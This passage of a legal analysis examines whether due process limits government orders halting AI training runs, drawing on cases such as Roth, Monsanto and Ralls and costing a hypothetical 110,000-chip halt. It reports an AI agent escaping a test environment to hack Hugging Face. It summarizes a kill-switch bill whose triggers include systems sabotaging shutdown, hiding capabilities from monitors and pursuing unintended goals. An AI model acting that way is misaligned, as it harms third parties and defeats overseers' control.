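A due process claim would have depended heavily on the conversations before 5:21 p.m. If Sacks is right, officials told Anthropic what worried them and gave it a chance to respond. Barchi got about the same before his suspension, although he had sixteen days. *Loudermill* also requires an explanation of the evidence. By that evening Anthropic had watched a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, so it knew far more about the government's concern than it had known about the Pentagon's sabotage theory. But the government had still not told it in writing what the danger was or what would end the restriction.

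The government had a stronger argument for urgency than in the Pentagon cases. Fable 5 was already in public use, so if the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, attackers could have used it at any time. That is closer to spoiled poultry on sale in a shop than to the 47 barrels in cold storage in Chicago. But if Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could still get from other models everything that shutting off Fable 5 took away. Officials could have checked this by running the same prompts on a few of those models, which would probably have taken less than a day.

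The settlement doesn't show who was right. The government can say the new classifier is a repair it would not have obtained without the order, and Anthropic can say the classifier blocked a technique that was never a serious threat. In *Hodel*, the Supreme Court treated quickly overturned orders as evidence that review worked, but here the government itself decided when to withdraw the order.

The episode is less relevant to training, because the danger Sacks described came from strangers using a finished model, and few people can use a model during training. An official who wanted to halt a run would have to explain what harm could happen before a hearing, and the June order offers no example of such harm. The order's effect on employees is more relevant. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If officials applied them to a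 model in training, a developer with many foreign engineers might have to pause the run even without an order to stop.

### The framework that followed

On June 2, ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before releasing powerful models. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticized it at the time as an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, the administration had still not published the resulting framework by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models the framework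 covered.

A voluntary system may leave a developer with less chance of a hearing than a formal order would. If a company delays a release because an official asked it to, there is no order to appeal, and a court would probably find no deprivation unless the company could prove that the request was really a threat. Since the June order, developers have reason to take such a request as a threat. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that fails the government's tests is allowed to see the results or respond to them.

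## Whether a training run is protected property

The Commerce Department withdrew its June order before any judge ruled on it, so no court decided whether Anthropic had lost anything that due process protects. A developer challenging a halt order would first have to show such a loss, because without one the Constitution doesn't require a hearing. A court would probably find that stopping a training run takes something protected, but the developer would have to identify which part of the run is protected.

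### An entitlement and a hope

The test for whether something is protected property comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth was an assistant professor at Wisconsin State University-Oshkosh, which declined to rehire him when his appointment ended on June 30, 1969. State law gave teachers tenure only after four years, and university rules let officials drop a newer teacher without giving a reason. Two lower courts ordered the university to explain its decision and hold a hearing because, in their view, Roth's interest in keeping his job outweighed the university's interest in acting summarily.

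Justice Stewart thought the lower courts had weighed Roth's interest too early. The weight of an interest helps decide what form a hearing should take, but whether due process applies at all depends on the nature of the interest. A person has property in a benefit only if he has "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it". Needing, wanting or expecting it is not enough. The entitlement must come from an independent source such as state law, not from the Constitution. Roth's appointment entitled him to work until June 30 and made no provision for the next year. He argued that the university rehired most teachers in his position, but he had not shown a practice firm enough to bind it.

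To establish a property interest, a developer therefore has to identify a right it holds and the law or contract that gives it that right. Showing that it has spent a billion dollars on a run, or that the finished model would be worth far more, isn't enough.

Stewart also explained why the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had a property interest in their payments even though they had not yet proved that they qualified. The statute entitled everyone who met its terms to payments, and the hearing let recipients try to show that they did. A person can therefore have a protected interest while its limits are still in dispute.

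### A business and its assets

*College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999) limits what a company may claim as property. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a New Jersey bank sold certificates of deposit for college costs, and a Florida state agency sold a competing tuition plan. The bank sued the agency, alleging that its brochures misdescribed the Florida plan. States are normally immune from such suits, and Congress could lift the immunity only to protect rights under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court therefore had to decide whether a competitor's false advertising deprives a business of property.

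In College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid (1999), Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that a competitor's false advertising about its own product does not deprive a business of property. He called the right to exclude others the hallmark of property, and the bank had no such right over Florida's description of Florida's product. The bank also argued that its business was property. Scalia agreed that the assets of a business, including its good will, are property, but held that "the activity of doing business, or the activity of making a profit" is not.

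A developer that complained only of losing the chance to train models and earn money from them would probably fail under this rule. But Florida's brochures had not interfered with any of the bank's assets, so Scalia did not have to consider a government order that bars a company from using assets it owns.

### The parts of a run

During a training run, a developer processes large amounts of data on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each step changes the model's weights slightly, and the developer regularly saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint, from which it can resume training. The run uses several assets, and the developer's rights in each come from a different kind of law.

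| Part of the run | Where the right comes from | What a halt does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the developer owns | State property law | Forbids one use of them |
| Rented computing time | Contract with a cloud company | Wastes it, unless the developer can use it for something else |
| Electricity and licensed data | Contracts | Leaves the developer paying for supplies it may not need |
| Partly trained weights | State trade secret law | Leaves them secret but unfinished |
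| Freedom to continue | None, unless a statute, contract or license grants it | Ends it for as long as the order lasts |

The chips are the easiest case because they are ordinary goods, like Fuentes's stove. Contracts are almost as easy, since the Supreme Court held in 1934 that valid contracts are property. But a contract's terms also limit the property right it creates, as the terms of Roth's appointment did. If a cloud company may suspend service whenever a government agency objects to a customer's work, the customer never had a firm right to uninterrupted computing. A data license may also expire during a halt, and the developer would have no claim to a renewal the contract did not promise.

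### Weights as trade secrets

The weights are harder to classify. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their intellectual property. Weights come from a mathematical process, so they lack the human authorship that copyright requires.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's takings clause protects trade secrets to the extent that state law treats them as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave EPA to register its pesticides. Congress later let EPA disclose much of this kind of data to the public and use one company's data to evaluate a competitor's application. Justice Blackmun reasoned that owners can assign trade secrets, put them in trust and lose them in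 bankruptcy, much as they can with physical goods. He took his definition of property from *Roth*, so a court would very likely reach the same result under the due process clause.

Trade secret protection lasts only while the owner keeps the secret. Weights published for anyone to download would not qualify, but even a developer that plans to publish its model normally keeps the weights private during training.

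*Monsanto* is most useful to a developer if officials seize the weights or make the developer share them. Blackmun wrote that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that its value lies in the advantage of having information that competitors lack. Once others could use Monsanto's data, it didn't matter that Monsanto could still use it. A halt order leaves the weights secret but bars the developer from finishing them, so the government could fairly argue that the trade secret is intact as property.

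The developer can answer that ownership includes more than keeping others out. Blackmun quoted a 1945 decision that described property as a group of rights, including the rights "to possess, use and dispose" of a thing. An owner who may keep a half-trained model but not improve it has lost much of its use, although the owner could still study it or perhaps sell it.

### Seizing, idling and delaying

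Officials who carry away chips or copy weights plainly deprive the owner of property. An order to idle the chips leaves them with the owner but takes away a use of them. That is probably also a deprivation under *Doehr* and *Hodel*, where the owners kept possession too.

The developer's loss from a halt depends on the order's wording. If the order bars all computing at a site, the chips earn nothing while they lose value as newer chips come out. If it stops only one run, the developer can move the chips to other work, such as answering customers' requests or training a smaller model. Its loss is then mostly the delay in finishing the large model, plus any contracts it made solely for that run. The narrower order is probably still a deprivation, since *Doehr* counted partial and temporary impairments, but the loss would carry less weight when a court balanced the interests.

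A developer that waits only because officials asked, with no threat of a penalty, keeps all its rights. If a competitor overtakes it in the meantime, the lost market value is not by itself a deprivation under GE.

### The wind farms in Oregon

The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is the national security case that addresses these questions most fully. The committee, known as CFIUS, is a group of federal officials that reviews transactions that could give foreigners control of an American business. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing. The four companies already held government permits, easements to build on local land, and contracts to sell power and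 connect to the grid.

Federal law lets a buyer ask CFIUS for clearance before or after a purchase. Ralls filed its notice in June, after the purchase, and only because CFIUS had said the Defense Department would otherwise start a review. Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation, but by its own account nobody told it what the concern was. On July 25 CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop all construction and operations and stay off the sites. An August order also restricted any sale of the companies. On September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies within ninety days. The orders did not disclose the evidence behind them.

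A trial judge ruled that Ralls had no protected interest because it had bought the companies knowing that the President might object and had passed up the chance to seek approval first. The government repeated both arguments on appeal, and a unanimous panel rejected them in an opinion by Judge Henderson, who later dissented in the Anthropic case.

She held that the rights under Oregon law had fully vested when the purchase closed. The chance that the federal government might later take them away did not make them contingent, because otherwise officials could avoid due process by announcing that they might act in the future. Ralls also did not forfeit the property by skipping clearance, because the regulations allowed a company to file afterwards. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the key fact was that Ralls already owned the companies when the review began.

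Ralls was therefore entitled to notice, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it before the President acted. Its presentation to CFIUS did not meet this requirement, because Ralls could not answer concerns it did not know about. The government also conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace, which raised the obvious question of why Ralls was treated differently. But the court did not review whether Ralls was dangerous, which the statute leaves to the President, or require officials to disclose classified material.

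Under *Ralls*, general warnings about AI regulation would not cancel a developer's rights in chips and contracts it had already acquired. The power and grid contracts in *Ralls* also closely resemble those that supply a data center. The comparison is weaker on the remedy, because Ralls had to give up its companies, whereas a halted developer keeps its assets.

The July and August orders were more like a halt order, since they stopped work at once and gave no reasons. Henderson did not decide whether Ralls should have had a hearing before CFIUS issued them. The lower court had dismissed the claims about these orders as moot after the President's order replaced them. Henderson reinstated the claims because a CFIUS freeze lasts at most ninety days, too short for Supreme Court review, and because Ralls planned to buy more wind farms and might face another freeze. A developer that plans more large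 runs could use this reasoning to continue a lawsuit after a short halt ends.

### The case that nothing is taken

A government lawyer could argue that a halt takes no property from the developer, which still owns its chips, holds its contracts and keeps its weights secret. The developer has lost only permission to carry on one activity, and *College Savings Bank* held that business activity is not property. It only hoped to have the finished model, as the professor in *Roth* only hoped for a second year of employment. The lawyer could add that owning something does not include a right to endanger other people with it, just as a car's owner has no right to drive it drunk. If the run is dangerous, stopping it therefore takes away nothing that belonged to the developer.

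The argument about danger is the strongest, and *Goldberg* supplies the best reply. A hearing would address whether this run is dangerous. If the government's allegation were enough to remove the property interest, nobody accused of misusing property could demand a hearing. North American Cold Storage had no right to sell rotten poultry, but the Court still looked for a process in which the owner could show that the poultry was sound.

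The comparison with *Board of Regents v. Roth* fails because Roth wanted a new benefit from the government, another year of teaching at a state university. A developer that trains a model on its own machines needs no such benefit, and it may use the machines as it likes unless a statute restricts that use. *College Savings Bank* is also distinguishable because it concerned statements in a competitor's brochure, not an order restricting an owner's use of its equipment under threat of penalties.

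The government's position improves as the order gets narrower. If officials forbade a developer only to train beyond a certain size, leaving it free to use the same chips for anything smaller, a court might see the order as an ordinary limit on the use of property, like those any safety rule imposes. The developer could still argue that officials had applied the limit to it alone because of disputed facts about its model, which is when hearings are most useful. It could also assert a liberty interest, as Anthropic did successfully in Judge Lin's summary judgment order.

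### What a licensing law would change

Congress could require a license for large training runs. If the law told officials to grant one to every developer that met listed conditions, and to revoke it only for stated reasons, the license would become the protected interest, as drivers' licenses are. The developer could then rely on its license instead of arguing that idle chips count as a loss. The remaining dispute would be about what process was due and when. Under *Loudermill*, Congress could not settle that dispute just by writing a procedure into the same law.

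Congress could instead let officials grant, refuse or withdraw permission as they saw fit. A developer would then have no more claim to permission than Roth had to a second year of teaching. Henderson distinguished *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) on this ground. In that case a company had attached Iranian assets under a federal license that the President could revoke at any time, and the Supreme Court held that its interest was too contingent to support a claim for compensation. Officials could likewise revoke a developer's license after a training run had begun. The developer would still own its chips, contracts and weights, so officials could not seize them without process, but it would have trouble claiming a right to use them for training.

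Notice of a licensing law would also weaken any claim for compensation. In *Monsanto*, the company had no takings claim for data it submitted after the 1978 amendments, because it then knew how EPA might use them. It had a stronger claim for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. However, that reasoning concerned whether a taking had occurred, and under *Ralls* a general warning does not remove the right to a hearing over property that has already vested. Congress also could not avoid a takings claim just by declaring that federal law overrides state property rights in weights. EPA made a similar argument about Monsanto's data, and Justice Blackmun answered that accepting it would leave the takings clause without force.

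States could try to strengthen developers' claims. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, recognizes a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. It would allow only restrictions that are narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary to serve a compelling government interest. *Roth* requires a property right to come from an independent source, and a state that enacted the bill would provide one for a developer's right to use its chips, not just keep them. The bill would help only to a limited extent, because a state cannot authorize what a valid federal law forbids, and the developer would already have a good argument from ordinary ownership.

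A first-time applicant for a federal license would have the hardest case, because it has no license to lose. *Roth* mentions one precedent in its favor. In the 1920s the Board of Tax Appeals refused to let a lawyer practice before it, although its published rules made lawyers eligible. The rules also let the Board refuse applicants at its discretion, but Chief Justice Taft wrote that it could do so only after a fair investigation, with notice and a chance to answer. The Court decided the case on other grounds, so his remark is not binding. Still, it suggests that an agency that publishes the conditions for a license may owe a hearing to a developer that appears to meet them, even if the statute says officials may refuse.

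## Would an order halting AI training meet the conditions?

A developer's chips and contracts would probably count as protected property, so a dispute over a halt order would mostly be about whether officials could stop the run first and hear from the developer afterwards. A judge would compare the order with summary actions that earlier courts had upheld or rejected. The Supreme Court decided all the cases below except the one from 2010 and the two from 2026.

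| Case and result | Harm feared | Standard for acting | Outside check beforehand | Time to a hearing | Remedy for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cold Storage* (1908), upheld | People eat bad food | Inspector finds the food unfit | None | Whenever the owner sues | Value of the food |
| *Yakus* (1944), upheld | Wartime inflation | Prices have risen or threaten to | None | Up to about 90 days for a first answer | Cap lifted for the future |
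| *Ewing* (1950), upheld | Buyers trust false claims | Probable cause | Attorney General files a court case | Trial of that case | Goods returned |
| *Hodel* (1981), upheld | Floods, slides, pollution | Imminent danger or significant, imminent environmental harm | None | 30 days, or the order expires | Order lifted, perhaps legal costs |
| *Mallen* (1988), upheld | Depositors lose confidence | Felony indictment and a possible threat to the bank | Grand jury | 30 days, plus 60 for a decision | Return to the job |
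| *General Electric* (2010), upheld | Pollution | There "may be" a substantial danger | Judge, if the company refuses to comply | When EPA sues | Nothing to pay, or costs repaid |
| *Anthropic*, section 4713 (2026), upheld | Supplier limits military software | Supply chain risk and an urgent security interest | None | Reasons after 16 days, final answer after 92 | Exclusion lifted |
| *Fuentes* (1972), rejected | Unpaid debts | Creditor's own claim | Clerk signs a form | Only in a lawsuit, if there is one | Goods returned, or damages |
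| *Barchi* (1979), rejected | Drugged racehorses | Positive test and a presumption | None | No deadline | None for lost racing days |
| *Good* (1993), rejected | Drug crime | Probable cause | Magistrate hears one side | No set date | House returned |
| *Anthropic*, section 3252 (2026), rejected | Sabotage of military software | Exclusion necessary, no lesser measure available | None | On appeal after the exclusion | Exclusion lifted |

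Urgency explains these results better than the outside check does. Bad food, a weak dam or wartime inflation could do harm during a hearing, unlike Fuentes's stove. The Supreme Court upheld mine inspectors' orders that nobody outside the agency had reviewed in advance, but it ruled against the seizure of Good's house even though a magistrate had approved it. In *Ewing*, *Mallen* and *General Electric* the government won without much urgency, but a court or a grand jury had a part in each of those procedures. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic fits the pattern only if the Pentagon could not wait.

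None of the procedures that courts upheld guaranteed compensation for business lost in the meantime. That would matter a good deal to an AI developer, because its main loss in a halt is time.

### One order to test

Suppose a federal agency orders an American developer to stop one training run immediately. The run uses 110,000 chips in a single data center. The developer must save a checkpoint, keep the weights, and not continue the run anywhere else, though it may use the chips for other work. The agency states its reasons in the order and threatens daily fines. It did not ask for the developer's side beforehand.

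An order halting AI training would easily serve an important public interest, the first *Fuentes* condition, if the agency was trying to prevent attacks on hospitals or power grids. But Stewart also required the action to be "directly necessary" to that interest. The agency would have trouble showing this if the danger came from releasing the model rather than training it.

Whether the order meets the official control condition would depend on Congress. An agency head, not a competitor, would sign the order, but Stewart also wanted a narrowly drawn statute, and Congress has not passed one aimed at training runs.

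Most of the argument would be about the need for very prompt action. The developer would ask what could go wrong between officials' decision to act and the end of a short hearing, perhaps two days later. Evidence that the finished model might be dangerous next year wouldn't show that anything could go wrong in those two days.

### What 5, 30 and 90 days would cost

The Mathews test also requires a court to consider what the developer loses. Rental prices give a rough idea of that loss. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, describes one cluster there of 110,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. In November 2026 the median listed price of the B300, the chip they use, was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 an hour reserved, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. At the reserved price, renting the cluster would cost 110,000 × $5.02 × 24, or about $13.3 million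 a day.

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so the table also includes an estimated cost of ownership. By Epoch AI's figures, the site had cost $9.1 billion before this cluster and $18.6 billion after it. Spread evenly over an assumed life of five years, the $9.5 billion difference is about $5.2 million a day.

| Basis | 5 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rent | $123 million | $738 million | $2.2 billion |
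| Reserved rent | $66 million | $398 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of ownership | $26 million | $156 million | $468 million |

The first two periods match the mining law's limits for answering a request for temporary relief and for holding a hearing, and the third matches the longest possible wait in Mallen.

The on-demand figures probably overstate the loss, since a customer who rents by the hour can stop renting. Reserved rent is a better measure for a tenant that must pay whether or not it uses the chips. All the figures are for chips that sit idle, but this order permits other uses, so the loss might be a fraction of these amounts.

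The developer should keep the work already done, because it can resume training from the checkpoint. Cloud companies already sell computing time that they may interrupt, at a discount of about 46 percent on the newest chips, and Sarı notes that it can suit jobs that save checkpoints. But a customer who loses one of those machines may restart on another, which this order forbids.

The developer might not recover its lead over competitors. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it grows by about 10 percent in 30 days and about a third in 90. A rival that begins three months later may therefore have a much larger machine. A five-day halt would hardly matter by this measure.

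A lost lead is probably not a deprivation in itself, but a court following Tatel's reading of *Doehr* could count it toward the seriousness of the halt. A developer that won would get permission to continue but probably no money, whereas Eldridge would have received back payments.

### Is a two-day hearing worth the wait?

To apply the cost-benefit reading of *Mathews*, suppose a two-day hearing would reduce the chance of a mistaken halt from 20 percent to 10 percent. Both percentages are invented, since no record of halt orders exists to estimate them from. If a mistaken halt lasts 30 days and costs $398 million, the hearing saves about $40 million on average.

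The main risk of holding the hearing first is the harm that might happen during those two days. If officials fear $100 million in damage, skipping the hearing makes sense only if the chance of that damage within two days is above 40 percent. For $10 billion in damage, a chance above 0.4 percent is enough.

The example also suggests a reason to be wary of deciding cases this way, since an official who imagines a large enough disaster can use a tiny probability that nobody can check to justify skipping any hearing. Under the mining law, the test is whether harm can reasonably be expected before someone can fix the problem. This is a better test because both sides can bring evidence on it. A judge reviewing a halt order would probably want similar evidence about how the harm could happen within days.

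A developer can also remove much of the urgency by offering to pause training for two days while it answers. Refusing to pause would strengthen the government's case, provided officials had told the developer what worried them.

### What officials can measure

A reviewer can check a mine inspector's judgment by looking at the dam and asking who lives below it, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. In June the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about how important a bypass was, even though people on both sides had seen what it did. The lack of an agreed measure raises the risk of error and makes it harder for the government to rely on *Hodel*, in which Marshall thought the law's criteria were specific.

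Congress could name particular tests and scores, much as Illinois assigned points to traffic offenses. Orders would then be easier to check. But the scores might still measure danger badly, and developers could train models to do well on the named tests without making the models safer.

The developer would also hold most of the evidence, which makes a hearing more valuable, though the government could fairly reply that a company has reasons to withhold bad results. The government could sensibly start by demanding specific records within a day. A developer would have a strong complaint if it complied and the government halted training without responding, but a weak one if it refused.

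### A cluster stays put, but weights don't

A large cluster is much more like the land in *Good* than the yacht in *Calero-Toledo*, because its owner could not hide it or move it during a two-day hearing. Colossus 2, for example, uses 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and Epoch AI tracks its construction by satellite.

Weights are more like the yacht, and in one respect harder to control, because a developer can send a copy abroad while the original stays where it was. Officials could therefore argue that a warning would defeat their order. But to continue training from the copy, the developer would need another cluster of similar power, and there are few of those. The risk of copying justifies an immediate order not to transfer or delete the weights, which would be a small burden on an honest developer. It's a much weaker reason to stop the run without notice.

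If officials closed a shared data center to stop one company's training run, they would also stop work that nobody had accused of being dangerous. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic and Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. Peckham disapproved of Chicago's closure of a whole warehouse over 47 barrels of poultry, and a judge would probably disapprove of closing a whole data center over one run. An order addressed to the data center's owner should at least identify the tenant and the run.

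### Going to a judge first

Kennedy's rule about lesser measures in *Good* covers only real property, but a developer could still argue that officials should have asked a judge for a temporary restraining order. Federal judges can issue one within hours. In an emergency they can issue one without hearing the other side, although that kind of order normally expires within fourteen days.

The Supreme Court reversed Judge Williams in *Hodel*, but his idea of hearings on two hours' notice suits AI training better than coal mines. Halt orders would be rare, and the officials involved would be working with lawyers in Washington, whereas a mine inspector may have to act on site, below a dam that could fail.

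A government lawyer could argue that a judge would understand little of the technical evidence after two hours and would accept the agency's account. The magistrate in *Good* also heard only one side, and Kennedy gave that approval little weight. Still, officials would have to put their reasons in a sworn statement, and the developer could ask the same judge the next day to lift the order. Officials would also need a legal basis for the suit, because a judge can't stop a lawful training run just because the government thinks it unwise.

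### After a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models escaped from a controlled environment and acted without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Suppose a developer is still training a model with such a record, and the agency orders the developer to stop.

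The government could cite an actual break-in, which the victim could confirm from its own records. The break-in would therefore provide some of the support for acting before a hearing that the indictment provided in *Mallen*. Developers also often have models practice tasks on computers in the later stages of training, so another escape could happen during training itself. If the developer can't explain how the model got out, it can't offer much assurance against another escape in the next two days.

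The developer would answer that its test environment failed, and that it can disconnect the model from outside networks and suspend the hacking tests within minutes. Stopping the whole run would also stop work that never touched another company's computers. If officials had known about the breach for two weeks, the developer could argue that they had time to call before issuing the order. But the Court let Massachusetts suspend Montrym's license 23 days after his arrest, which weakens that argument.

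On these facts, a court would probably uphold a halt of a few days while someone outside the company checked the containment. A 30-day halt would be harder to defend if the developer had repaired the fault on the third day. Scalia's remark in *Homar* about the dropped charges suggests that officials would then owe the developer a prompt hearing.

### On a forecast

Now suppose the model has harmed nobody, but officials have tested the developer's smaller models and predict that the new one will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

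Officials would argue that they can act before any harm occurs. The mining law covers harm that inspectors can reasonably expect, and *Cold Storage* let a city treat a whole class of food as too risky to leave alone. If someone stole the model's weights, no later order would get every copy back. The dangerous ability might also appear sooner than anyone predicts, so officials can't safely plan to hold a hearing just before they expect it.

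The developer would argue that a half-trained model in a data center can't contribute to a weapon until someone releases it, steals it or misuses it from inside. Officials could forbid its release immediately without stopping the training run. If the danger is forecast to be 60 days away, they could give notice today and hold a hearing within ten days. The developer could also let government testers examine each checkpoint and agree to stop training if the results passed a set limit.

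The developer has the better argument against a halt without notice, because officials who can predict a danger weeks ahead can usually also schedule a hearing. The officials' best reply is that a theft could happen at any time, but they would need some evidence that the developer's security was failing now. Their case would be much stronger if they gave two days' notice with their reasons, considered the developer's reply and then ordered the halt, the kind of process that sufficed in *Mathews*.

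### On a directive without a statute

Finally, suppose the President signs a directive against "unsafe" AI training, and an official applies it to one company without citing any law.

Government lawyers would rely on the President's responsibility for national security and on courts' reluctance to second-guess national security decisions. If the directive covered every large developer, they would also argue that a general rule doesn't require individual hearings. Holmes made that point in *Bi-Metallic*, but about a decision that state law had authorized.

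The developer could win without raising a due process claim. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The directive would also fail the *Fuentes* condition that requires a narrowly drawn statute.

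For these reasons the government would probably look for a statute to cite, as it did with the export laws in June, and the two sides would then argue over whether that statute covers training. The developer's practical problem would be waiting for a court to rule. Judge Lin blocked the section 3252 designation quickly, 17 days after Anthropic's complaint. Seventeen idle days on the cluster described above would cost about $225 million at the reserved price.

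### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the House would give the government statutory authority for at least some shutdown orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted to pass it before the session ended. The details below come from a draft dated July 13 that Lieu's office published, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

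The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Outside structured testing, that means any of the following:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
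- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill requires that an incident has already occurred, so a forecast would not be enough. That brings it closer to the break-in version of the halt order, where the government's case is strongest. But three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, and the Secretary doesn't have to find that any danger continues, although *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the power as one over models that put human life or the economy at risk. Read literally, the provision on unintended goals could cover a customer-service model that games its performance score.

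The main limit is that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary could suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from running, or shut it down. These options would help the government answer an argument like Kennedy's in *Good*, and a reviewer could ask why a milder one was not enough.

### Would the bill reach a training run?

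The draft's list of actions doesn't mention training. The Secretary could argue that the list isn't exhaustive, because an order "may include" the listed actions, and that shutting a system down includes ending its training. But the definitions make an order halting training difficult to justify, because the draft covers a company only if it offers the technology to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in training normally has no customers or revenue, so the government would have to treat it as part of the same technology as the developer's existing products.

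The remaining threshold would rarely matter, because the bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and the 110,000-chip cluster would exceed that amount in about four to eight days.

The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule, within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so a later rule might cover unreleased models. The Office of Surface Mining similarly redefined environmental harm in 1982 to include mining without a permit. If Homeland Security expanded its definitions to cover unreleased models, a developer could argue that the agency had rewritten limits set by Congress, and a court would have to decide how much the power to "update" allows.

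It's unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The draft exempts red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, but defines it as taking place in "a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the testing ended when the models got out. However, the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the fact that the model was unreleased would still be a problem for the government.

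### Notice and review under the bill

The developer would get no notice or hearing before the order, and the draft doesn't require the order to give reasons. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline and doesn't require the Secretary to send the developer a copy. Mine inspectors, by contrast, must describe the danger and the remedy in the order itself.

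After that the process moves quickly:

1. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition doesn't suspend the order.
2. The Secretary must decide within five days of the petition. If no decision comes, the law treats the petition as denied.
3. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

These deadlines are far better than those in the export rules, under which Anthropic could have waited indefinitely for an answer. A company could reach a court within about a week. But the official who issued the order also decides the petition, with no hearing, and the company may have to write it without knowing the evidence. The bill also gives a company only two days to contest an order about an incident, though it allows 15 days to report an incident to the government.

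The mining law lets a mine reopen if officials don't hold a timely hearing, but under this bill the company would stay shut down. The order has no expiry date. The D.C. Circuit could probably suspend the order during a case, as Anthropic asked it to do with the Pentagon's exclusion, but the draft doesn't mention temporary relief or specify how closely the judges should examine the facts.

A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That is between the daily rent for the 110,000-chip cluster at reserved prices and at on-demand prices. The draft has no counterpart to the "sufficient cause" defense in the EPA cleanup law. Good faith would be only one factor in setting the penalty, so disobeying the order would be a risky way to get a hearing.

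One useful provision requires the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system was operating). Unlike the poultry in *Cold Storage*, the model would still exist for a later judge to examine, and the company could put it back into service if it won.

If Congress passed the draft unchanged, a facial challenge would probably fail, because it would have to meet the same demanding test as in *Hodel* and the draft provides a quick decision and access to a court. A company that received an unexplained order over an incident that had already ended would have a much better case.

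### Features the cases favor and those in doubt

An order would be most likely to meet the conditions if Congress had authorized it for specified dangers that could cause harm before a hearing. The agency should identify the training run and present its evidence, without restricting the developer's other work. Under the cases, confirmation from someone outside the agency would also help. A hearing within days would help most, especially if the order expired when officials missed the date. Together, *Hodel* and *Barchi* strongly support such a deadline, although no decision requires every summary order to expire automatically.

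It's less clear how far danger to property or computer systems justifies summary action, which Marshall allowed mostly for danger to life. Relying on secret evidence would create another uncertainty for officials, because under *Ralls* the developer would be entitled only to the unclassified evidence, and there might be very little of that if an intelligence agency found the danger.

The courts also have not settled what a company should receive after a mistaken order. Peckham relied on the owner's right to collect the value of good poultry, while in *Hodel* Marshall accepted a law that paid nothing for Paramount's flooded coal. A developer that lost 90 days would cite Peckham, and the government would cite Marshall, whose opinion is more recent and involves a more similar case. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by promising to pay for idle chips if a halt proved unjustified. At the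 ownership figure above, a mistaken five-day halt would cost the Treasury about $26 million.
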